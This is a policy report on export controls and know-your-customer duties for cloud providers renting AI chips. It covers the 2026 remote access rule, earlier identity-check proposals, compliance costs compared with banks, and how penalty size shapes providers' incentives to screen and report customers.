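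A server maker that checked carefully and was deceived should not be liable under this part of the rule, because what counts for an export is what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. The operator is in a weaker position, because it knows its own tenants and its duty still applies when the chips' use changes. This division is sensible, since each firm has to check the customer it deals with. But when chips are rented through a chain of companies, the rule's reference to "indirect" access covers the final user, whom the first company may have no practical way to identify.

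Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty for a violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. If a server maker sold 900 H100s at $30,000 each without a required licence, the sale would be worth $27 million and the civil penalty could reach $54 million. That would exceed the profit on the sale, but whether it deterred the company would also depend on how likely BIS was to catch it.

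### Exemptions and deadlines

The data-centre part of the rule doesn't require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or chooses what a social media user sees next. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters because recommendation is a large business for Chinese internet companies, which can use the same chips to train language models.

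The exemption also makes the provider's job harder because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. The rest of the data-centre test depends on who the customer is and how many chips it uses, which a provider can establish from documents and bills. The monitoring software that Rahman and Tajdari tested can tell training from other work, but companies also train recommendation systems, so detecting training would not show whether the exemption applies. A provider would therefore rely largely on what the customer told it, unless the customer agreed to have its code inspected.

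A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. This part exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence. It would still need a licence under the data-centre part if it then rented more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company.

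The monthly reports are routine, like a bank's reports on large cash transactions, and don't depend on suspicion. BIS's summary of the rule lists no counterpart to the suspicious activity report (SAR). A provider that has doubts about a customer must resolve them, apply for a licence or refuse the business. BIS may never learn of the customers a provider refuses.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This gives them a reason to comply, because an operator that can't buy more chips will soon fall behind its rivals.

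The government did not consult the public before the rule took effect. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department used its authority under the 2018 Act to skip the usual notice and comment. Firms can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are counted. BIS could then revise the rule, but operators have to comply in the meantime.

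### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces Chinese companies' freedom to rent these chips to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not wholly abandon it.

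Sanctions law bars American cloud providers from serving people or companies on the Treasury Department's list of blocked persons. A provider can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know whom it was dealing with, which is close to strict liability. But the ban covers only listed persons and companies they own, and most Chinese AI developers are not on the list.

In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with a parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever the company itself was. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Malaysia could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent.

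Exporters later became unsure whether that requirement still applied, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved it to a different part of the regulations through a rule it then decided not to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence did not have to stop using them, at least until further notice.

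Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend its past business as well as change how it operates.

### Identity checks that never reached the cloud

The US government had tried a more direct approach that did not depend on a chip being exported. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Its purpose was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names and using them for attacks.

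Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI to this project. The Commerce Department was to require providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders, the one that Allison and Triolo analysed. It would have required providers to:

- record each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses, and identify its beneficial owners;
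- make their foreign resellers run similar checks;
- certify every year that their identification programme met the rule;
- report foreign customers' training of large models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

Providers with a good programme for deterring abuse of their services could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. Assessing a provider's programme resembles the way bank examiners judge a bank's procedures, and the exemption would have rewarded providers that found better ways to detect abuse than collecting documents.

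The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 but did not adopt a final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back, removing the instruction to report foreign training runs. He did not revoke his own 2021 order that day, so the department still had a basis for an identity rule. Such a rule would cover the operator in Virginia that the remote access rule appears to miss.

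Order 14110 also included a duty with a clearer AI safety purpose. Companies that acquired or owned a very large computing cluster were to report its location and computing power to the government, whatever the nationality of its users. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or very roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the bit length. BIS proposed a quarterly reporting system for developers and cluster owners in September 2024, but it too was unfinished when Biden left office. The reports would not have told regulators who was renting the clusters.

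California's legislature came closest to imposing KYC duties for the sake of AI safety. Its bill SB 1047, which passed in August 2024, mainly regulated developers, but one section covered operators of computing clusters. If a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose;
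- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep the IP addresses and times at which the customer connected;
- retain records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly.

These are three of the four tasks a gatekeeper could have, with the records replacing suspicion reports. The bill applied to both Californian start-ups and foreign companies. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so the $184 million run for which the young company wanted 25,000 chips would have just met it.

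The bill might not have covered the operator, because it used the same definition of a cluster as Order 14110. A provider whose connected machines had just enough room for those 25,000 chips would probably have fallen below the definition's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The duty would then have applied to the largest providers, which are the least likely to neglect it, but not to many of the smaller ones that a customer avoiding scrutiny would prefer.

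Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill as a whole could give the public a false sense of security, because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A KYC duty with a compute threshold has the same weakness, as Egan and Heim acknowledged.

### What chip sellers and manufacturers have to check

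Exporters had to screen their customers long before the AI boom. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, they should look for red flags, which are signs that a buyer may not be what it seems, and resolve them before shipping. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes December 2024 controls that were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and that also added to the list of red flags.

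BIS issued further guidance for AI chips in May 2025. Its red flags included a customer that appeared only after the first chip controls of October 2022, a buyer that would not say where its headquarters were, and a data centre that could not show it had the power and equipment to run the chips it had ordered. These signs are more useful than the general red flags because a shell company can forge an invoice more easily than it can build a power supply. The guidance did not make every check compulsory, but an exporter that ignored a red flag would find it hard to argue later that it did not "know" where the chips were going.

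A policy statement on cloud providers, issued at the same time, warned that a firm might need a licence if it knew that a provider would use its chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller could rarely have known both. The remote access rule is easier to apply because it depends on the number of chips rather than the model's purpose.

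On the same day as the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in its last week. The rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for the United States' closest allies, and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. It would also have controlled exports of the model weights, the numbers learned in training, of the most powerful closed models. Firms would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, two days after the announcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The remote access rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

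The Diffusion Rule tried to control where compute was built, while the remote access rule mainly controls who uses it. That puts more of the work on data-centre operators, because only they can keep the count when a limit depends on the customer's parent company, whereas a government official could in principle keep it under a national limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also set out checks for manufacturers, both the foundries that make chips to other companies' designs and the firms that package the finished chips. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS trusts the designer or they can show that it is not. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement.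 These checks apply at the narrowest point of the supply chain, because a designer that a leading foundry refuses has very few alternatives.

BIS also uses licences to make buyers act as gatekeepers. In October 2024 it created a scheme that lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In exchange for faster access, a data centre may have to give BIS details of its customers. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to cooperate, which they lack under most KYC duties.

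A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January goes further and applies to buyers in China. It allows BIS to license certain sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The company that receives the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips before they ship. The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are.

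This condition makes a Chinese company responsible for keeping the Chinese military, among others, away from its chips. BIS can refuse the next licence if it suspects a failure, but it can't easily inspect the customer files. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a heated debate in industry, government and Congress over whether the controls on these sales are too weak or so strict that the sales are practically impossible.

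### Bills that would add to these duties

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to the use of a controlled chip through the cloud. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had passed the House. The remote access rule already covers some of this use, but the bill would give BIS a firmer legal basis because the agency would no longer have to show that the chip itself was exported or transferred. That could allow BIS to regulate an American data centre's Chinese customers.

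The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chip firms to equip exported chips with a way of verifying their location, such as the timing method described earlier. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This duty would be the nearest thing in export law to a bank's suspicious activity report, but it would concern the chip's whereabouts, and BIS would not learn from it how a customer used a chip that had stayed in place. In November 2026, senators were still seeking legislation to track AI chips, according to ABC News.

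### Safety laws regulate developers instead

All the binding duties described here serve export control or sanctions. Some of BIS's reasons for the remote access rule resemble AI safety concerns, including the danger that advanced models could help someone develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. But the rule addresses that danger only when the company using the chips has its headquarters or parent in a country the rule targets.

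The main AI safety laws impose duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It omits the duties that its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have imposed on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates developers and does not require cloud providers to screen anyone.

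The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer must notify the European Commission and document how much compute it used. A cloud provider's records could confirm that figure, but the Act does not require the provider to report it or to check who its customer is.

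Three more proposals were before the US Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The main measures that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) also concern developers and their models. These measures include government evaluations and the power to block a dangerous release.

For now, an American cloud provider that received the young company's order for 25,000 chips would have to make sure it was not dealing with anyone under sanctions. If the company was American and the data centre was in the United States, the provider could then accept the order without asking what the model was for.

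## What would screening cost, and who would pay?

If the law required a cloud provider to ask the young company about its 25,000 chips, the provider would first have to write procedures, train staff and buy software. Then it would have to pay for each customer check. Honest customers would have to wait, and some would give up or go elsewhere. The government would need people to read what the providers sent in. There are public estimates of the setup and per-customer costs, but very little on lost sales.

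### The Commerce Department's estimate

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposed identity rule for cloud providers would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate included 25 cloud providers. The high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most would not be affected because they did not resell cloud services.

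The department estimated how many hours managers and lawyers would spend on each task and multiplied them by average wages, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. An average firm would need 274 hours to learn about the rule, write an identification programme and start using it. Updating and certifying the programme would then take 91 hours a year. Firms with foreign resellers would need another 184 hours to instruct them and process their reports. Checking a customer would take 20 minutes, as would reporting a foreign customer's training run.

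If a manager's time costs about $120 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $40. In the high estimate, the industry spends $71.5 million a year on checking customers, or about $39,000 per firm, enough for roughly 1,000 checks each. It spends slightly more, $72.8 million, on updating the programmes, because the department allowed for up to three updates a year. A firm with only a few hundred new foreign customers would therefore spend more on updating its programme than on checking customers.

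The high estimate probably counts far too many firms but understates the cost to the largest. A hyperscaler surely opens many more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year, especially as the proposal covered free trials. A million new accounts would cost $40 million to check. Providers would also have to question their American customers, since they can't tell who is foreign without asking. The department counted only the cost of staff time, not software or lost business. It also lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

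The remote access rule also takes time to comply with and could make operators less flexible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), an unrelated rule, estimates that the agency's standard application form takes 29.7 minutes. That can only cover filling in the form, and finding out who ultimately owns a customer takes much longer. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest, so that BIS does not count the sites together. An operator that did this would lose some flexibility, because it could no longer move those customers' work to idle chips at another site.

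### What banks spend

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) measured what 11 banks spent on compliance in 2018, including staff time, software and outside contractors. The sample was deliberately varied but too small to represent all banks. Costs ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $50 billion in assets.

Compliance took a larger share of operating expenses at small banks, about 2% at the three smallest and 0.6% at the three largest. But size did not explain all of the variation. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that the lowest share, 0.4%, was at a community bank, while one credit union spent 4.9%. The type of customer also matters. One credit union filed 17,691 reports on large cash transactions because it served cash-heavy money businesses, while another of similar size filed 42.

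Checking a new customer cost the banks between $5 and $44. Staff needed about 30 minutes for a personal account but more than an hour for a business account, often because they had to identify its owners. The Commerce proposal also required providers to identify owners, so 20 minutes looks optimistic for corporate customers unless software does most of the checking.

Suspicious activity reports were much more expensive, at about $300 to $18,000 each. Around 83% of that spending went on monitoring transactions and investigating alerts, and only 7% on completing and filing the reports. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts to produce nine reports. The Commerce Department's 20 minutes may be enough for a provider to report that a customer has started a training run of a certain size. If providers had to report suspicious customers instead, they would have to investigate first, and their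 costs could be closer to a bank's.

Companies that sell compliance software also publish estimates, but they have an interest in making compliance look expensive because their products are supposed to save money. Totals also depend on what they include. GAO estimated that one bank spent about $15 million, while the bank gave its compliance department's budget as $13 million. The budget included office space and travel, which GAO left out, but not the time of tellers and branch managers, which GAO counted. A vendor's total is of little use unless the vendor explains what it includes.

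### The same programme at a large and a small provider

Suppose a screening programme costs $500,000 a year to run, whatever the provider's size, plus $40 to check each new customer. The table applies these hypothetical costs to two providers.

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| New customers to check each year | 100,000 | 500 |
| Fixed cost | $500,000 | $500,000 |
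| Cost of checks | $4 million | $20,000 |
| Total | $4.5 million | $520,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.045% | 2.6% |

If both providers make a 10% profit, screening would take less than half a percent of the large provider's profit and about a quarter of the small one's. The small provider can't easily raise its prices by 2.6% when its larger rival's costs have barely changed.

As a share of revenue, the small provider's burden in this example is nearly 60 times the large one's. Among the banks GAO studied, the gap was only about threefold, because the small banks had simpler programmes. When banks had to start identifying the owners of their business customers, a credit union that opened one such account in 2018 spent less than $100 to comply. A very large bank that opened more than 36,000 spent $3.7 million, or about $100 per account.

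Simple methods also have costs. One small credit union searched its records by hand whenever FinCEN sent out a list of suspects. Each search took about eight hours, and this kind of information sharing made up nearly a third of its compliance spending. Most of the other banks used software that finished each search in an hour or less.

The Department of Commerce would have let cloud providers fit their programmes to their size and risks. A firm that only resold another provider's services could have adopted that provider's programme by agreement. The department's high estimate, excluding customer checks, is about $55,000 per firm. If the small provider's fixed cost fell to that level, its total cost would be $75,000, or just under 0.4% of revenue.

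Fixed costs favour the largest clouds, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on how elaborate a screening programme the law requires. It also depends on how many customers a provider has. A small host with thousands of individual accounts has far more checking to do than a neocloud that rents all its chips to three large companies.

### Checking only the largest orders

A high compute threshold would remove most of the checks. If only 30 of the large provider's customers planned to use more than 10^26 operations, and it spent $50,000 investigating each, the total would be $1.5 million. Basic checks on 100,000 customers would cost $4 million, even though each investigation costs more than 1,000 times as much as a basic check. The provider would still have to monitor its other customers enough to notice when several accounts belonged to one customer.

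Raising a reporting threshold saves less when the duty to report depends on suspicion. According to FinCEN figures that GAO cites, doubling the dollar thresholds for banks' reports would have cut the number of cash reports in 2018 by 65% but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

A compute threshold also exempts most small providers without naming them. At $2.65 per H100 per hour, the small provider in the table, with $20 million in revenue, could have only about 860 H100s rented out all year, far too few for a run of 10^26 operations. A customer planning a run of that size couldn't avoid the checks by moving to this provider, but could still try to split the work among many providers.

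A general exemption for small firms is riskier. The Department of Commerce rejected one in 2024, arguing that attackers could use unregulated small providers to harm the wider network. That argument is good when the rule is aimed at hackers, because a hacker may need only one server and would rent it from an exempt provider if Amazon refused. It is much weaker for large training runs, which a small provider can't host.

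The remote access rule applies to the small provider if its chips are abroad, because its 860 H100s exceed the limit of about 760. At most one customer could exceed that limit alone, so one thorough investigation might be enough. But if BIS adds together all customers with Chinese parent companies, the provider will have to find out who owns each customer.

### Delay and refused customers

The young company's 25,000 chips would rent for about $1.6 million a day. If they sat idle for a week while the provider checked its customer, the provider would lose $11 million in rent, far more than the check itself would cost. The provider can usually avoid this loss by doing the check during the weeks of negotiation.

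Delays matter more for small orders. A customer that wants 64 chips for three days of fine-tuning expects to start almost immediately, and may go elsewhere if verification takes as long as the job. A rule that covers every foreign account would delay many such customers, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt them.

Government licences can cause delays that a provider cannot control. If an operator in Japan kept 900 H100s idle while it waited for BIS to approve a tenant, it would lose about $400,000 in rent a week. It could rent the chips to someone else, and would probably lose little if chips were scarce. The tenant it turned away would then bear most of the loss.

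Banks also save on compliance by turning business away. Ten of the 11 banks in GAO's study limited riskier products, customers or locations. At least six did not serve money services businesses, and one small bank decided not to open a branch near a college because monitoring its many international students would have been too expensive. GAO's cost figures don't include the effect on students who had to bank elsewhere.

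### The regulator's own bill

The Department of Commerce expected its identity rule to cost the government $409,200. It assumed that two officials would each spend 10 hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. These figures multiply to $1,023,000, so the department either made an error or left out an assumption. Either amount is tiny compared with the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS, but both cover only the review of notifications, not investigations or inspections.

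Reports based on suspicion could cost a regulator much more. If officials spent 10 minutes on each of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that FinCEN received in fiscal year 2025, the work would take 800,000 hours and cost about $82 million at the same hourly rate. FinCEN instead leaves investigators to search its database, but supervising their access also costs money. Partly for this reason, FinCEN rejected about 39% of the 103 law enforcement agencies that applied for direct access between 2015 and 2018, according to GAO.

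A compute regulator that received a few dozen reports a year could read every one carefully, but it would have more trouble hiring people who could judge whether a training run was dangerous. Avellar and Grunewald propose using private auditors, which would move some of this cost to industry if the companies paid them.

### Would foreign customers leave American clouds?

American providers worry that screening will drive foreign customers to competitors. Allison and Triolo recount that a previous attempt to write identity rules stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected. They also describe allied governments' unease about relying on American cloud providers, which Washington could order to cut off a customer. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".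 Allison and Triolo thought such rules might help Europeans who wanted security certifications that favoured local providers.

They suggested US officials could reply that the rules would initially apply only to the handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. Most of the important developers in allied democracies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. But that would address only the objection to reporting training runs, because the identity checks would have applied to every foreign account, including those of companies that had nothing to do with AI.

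No one can measure how many customers the 2024 proposal would have driven away, because it never took effect. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have kept a little over 60% of the rental market since 2023, despite years of European complaints about American access to data. This suggests customers don't leave easily. But the figure is worldwide, so losses in Europe might not show up in it. None of those customers had to go through the proposed checks, either.

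Whether a customer can leave depends on what it needs. A French retailer could move its website to a European host fairly easily, but a French AI developer would struggle to find 25,000 advanced chips outside the American clouds. It also depends on whether the duty applies to American providers or American chips. A customer could escape the 2024 identity checks by moving to a foreign cloud with no American connection. The remote access rule would still apply if that cloud used controlled American chips, so a Chinese developer would need a supplier with other chips, such as Huawei. Allison and Triolo noted that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were already competing with American clouds in some markets, especially poorer countries.

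The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule may face import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. The threat may discourage governments from sheltering lax providers, but it also gives them another reason to want chips that Washington doesn't control. Allison and Triolo suggested a less provocative arrangement, in which developers would report to their own governments and those governments would share selected information. American cloud providers would only confirm that a customer had reported, so a French developer, for example, would have less reason to avoid them.

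### Who pays in the end

Providers would pay first, but they could pass on to customers much of any cost that all their competitors also faced. Ten of the 11 banks GAO studied charged no separate compliance fee, but some of them set interest rates and account fees to cover general overheads, so their customers were probably paying anyway. The other, a credit union, charged money services businesses a monthly fee towards the cost of monitoring them. A cloud provider could similarly charge for a difficult investigation. A $50,000 fee would hardly matter to the young company placing a $184 million order, but it would rule out the $12,000 fine-tuning job.

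A small provider with unusually high costs would have to absorb most of them or sell the business to a larger rival. Taxpayers would fund the regulator and could also pay for work that every provider would otherwise repeat. The federal database of company owners might have spared providers some of that work, but without it each provider must pay for its own search.

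## Why might a provider report too little, or too much?

A provider that checks a customer properly may find that it has to refuse or report that customer. It can then lose the customer's business, which usually costs far more than the check. Legal penalties are meant to make ignoring a problem cost even more, but this works only if the penalties are large enough and the government is likely enough to find out.

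### When does a penalty outweigh the profit?

Suppose a buyer offers V dollars for chips that a chip firm may not sell without a licence. The firm's profit margin is m, so the sale earns it mV. The government has a probability p of discovering the sale, and then imposes the maximum civil penalty of twice the transaction's value. On average the firm expects to pay 2pV, so the penalty alone deters the sale only if:

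2pV > mV, which means p > m/2

The size of the sale cancels out. At a margin of 75%, p, the chance of paying the maximum penalty, must exceed 37.5% for the average penalty to exceed the profit. On the earlier $27 million sale of 900 H100s, a firm with that margin would earn $20.25 million, which equals the average penalty when p is 37.5%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* confirms the limit of twice the transaction's value and puts the fixed alternative at $374,474 per violation. That amount dates from January 2025 and still applies because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. The fixed amount is the higher limit only for sales below about $187,000, roughly the price of six H100s.

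A margin of 75% is realistic for Nvidia, whose gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products) has been close to that in most quarters since late 2023. But the gain from a forbidden sale may be much smaller than the margin. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the same chips to another buyer, so refusing the sale loses it only the extra that the forbidden buyer would have paid. A server maker may earn only about 10% on a sale. The table shows how likely detection must be in each case.

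| Gain from the sale, as a share of its price | Penalty of half the price | Penalty equal to the price | Penalty of twice the price | Penalty of four times the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | cannot deter | 75% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The smaller penalties matter because BIS does not always impose the maximum. It did impose the maximum in February 2026, when the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million. If BIS settled for half the value of a sale, a firm with a 75% margin would still profit even if it were caught every time.

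Nobody knows how likely detection is, because the sales that BIS misses don't appear in its records. The government would almost certainly find out if Nvidia sold directly to a well-known Chinese company, but the chance could be far below 37.5% if it sold to a shell company through two resellers. David Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators were exploiting his limited staff by using more complex international networks. He called the current financial penalties "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He was asking for a larger budget and tougher penalties, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses. But his division had only $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to enforce controls on all dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses).

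A bill before the U.S. Congress would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. That would halve the required chance of detection, to 18.75% for a firm with a 75% margin. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026) lists a Senate version introduced in June.

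### What the sum leaves out

The government can take back the profit as well as impose a civil penalty. In the example, doing both would lower the required chance of detection from 37.5% to about 27%. In fiscal year 2025, Peters's division generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures.

The threat of prison for wilful violations probably does more than any fine to stop executives of a large American company from knowingly supplying chips to a forbidden customer, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The threat does less to deter a company that merely asks too few questions, because prosecutors have to prove that somebody broke the law deliberately. The recent chip cases that Peters cited were against alleged smugglers.

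BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. Other businesses may not take part in any export transaction with a company under such an order. BIS can issue a temporary order without a conviction and without first hearing from the company. Temporary orders last up to 180 days and can be renewed. An overseas data-centre operator that could no longer buy American chips might lose $500 million in future business, and even a 5% chance of that loss would add $25 million to the expected cost of a forbidden deal.

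This threat is much less believable against Nvidia. Banning its exports would also hurt American cloud companies with data centres abroad, allied governments and many investors, so officials would be very reluctant to do it. This makes Nvidia the hardest firm to punish severely, even though it has the highest margin and therefore needs the strongest deterrent.

Reputation is harder to value. Nvidia's customers mostly want their chips on time, and few would switch suppliers because Nvidia had sold to the wrong company. A scandal could do more damage politically, since it would strengthen the case in Congress for stricter controls on all of Nvidia's sales.

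### Customers that are also investments

The calculation also assumes a provider has only one sale to lose. For the largest cloud providers, a few AI developers account for a large share of future business. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft.

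Providers also own parts of the developers they serve. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in March 2025. Later investments will have changed these holdings.

Suppose a cloud provider owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion and finds that the developer has broken a safety rule. If reporting it would reduce the developer's value by 5%, the provider would lose $2.5 billion on its shares, plus any lost rent. If the penalty for not reporting were twice the value of a $184 million order, or $368 million, the provider would be better off staying silent even if the government were certain to find out.

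A provider that owns shares in a developer also has a reason to prevent disasters, because it loses money if the developer causes one. It might press the developer to fix dangerous problems, and may have better access to the managers than an ordinary supplier. But it would prefer to do this privately. A regulator that wanted to know about such problems would have to require a report even when the provider believed the developer had already fixed them.

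### Could a provider report a rival?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete with some of the developers they host, and a duty to report suspicions would give them a way to cause trouble for a rival. If the law copied the rules for banks, the provider could not be sued over a report. The report would also be secret, so the developer might never learn why the regulator had started asking questions.

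If a regulator paused the young company's 116-day training run for two weeks to investigate, the company would still owe about $22 million in rent unless its contract excused it, and a rival might release its own model first.

Reporting a competitor could also hurt the provider. Other developers might leave a cloud company they suspected of reporting its competitors, and Google would reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic if it damaged the company. These deterrents are weaker when the developer is small and the provider has no stake in it. No law yet requires cloud providers to report AI developers on suspicion, so there is no record of how often they would abuse such a duty.

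A fixed trigger would remove most of the opportunity to report only rivals, because the provider would have to report every customer above a certain amount of compute, including its own AI division. For other reports, the regulator could require specific evidence and penalise a provider that knowingly filed a false report.

### How large fines can bury the useful reports

A provider can also report too much simply to protect itself. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how this happens in banking. A bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is dirty. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank only if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report.

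The bank pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, apart from the cost of the report. It will therefore report whenever:

qIF > c

Here q is the chance that the customer is guilty, given the signal; I is the chance that the government will prove it without a report; F is the fine; and c is the cost of reporting. As F rises, the bank reports customers with lower and lower q, and eventually reports everyone.

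The same thing could happen to a cloud provider. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, including 20 wrongdoers. A check costs $5,000 per customer and gives the right answer 90% of the time. A report costs another $5,000, and the provider can't file one without checking first. The authorities have enough staff to investigate 100 customers, and they would expose one in ten unreported wrongdoers through tip-offs or random investigations.

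The check flags 116 customers, of whom 18 are wrongdoers. It clears the other 884, including two wrongdoers, so a cleared customer has about a 0.23% chance of being one. The table shows what the provider does at three levels of fine.

| Fine for each wrongdoer it fails to report | The provider's cheapest choice | Reports | Wrongdoers found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Check nobody | 0 | 2 |
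| $10 million | Check everyone and report those flagged | 116 | about 16 |
| $50 million | Check everyone and report everyone | 1,000 | 2 |

If the fine is $1 million, the provider expects to pay $2,000 in fines per customer, which is less than the cost of a check. If the fine is $50 million, the provider expects to pay about $11,300 in fines for each cleared customer it doesn't report, so it spends $5,000 on a report instead. It starts reporting cleared customers when the fine reaches about $22 million. Above that, investigators do no better than they would with no reports, because they can no longer tell which customers the provider really suspected.

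Takáts proposes lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks with good reporting records, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $10,000 fee would raise the cost of each report to $15,000. The provider would then stop reporting the customers it had cleared, even if the fine were $50 million, but would still report those it had flagged. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

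He also concludes that fines for not reporting should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government would investigate a more harmful crime harder, which would raise the expected fine and push banks towards reporting everyone. This depends on the extra investigation taking place, which a compute regulator with a handful of inspectors could not assume.

### How good is the evidence for crying wolf?

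Takáts found that American data fitted his model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

This is fairly weak evidence, because prosecutions depend on many other things. After the attacks of September 2001, for instance, prosecutors may have spent more time on other crimes. The figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out a drug trafficker whose bank helped convict him of trafficking.

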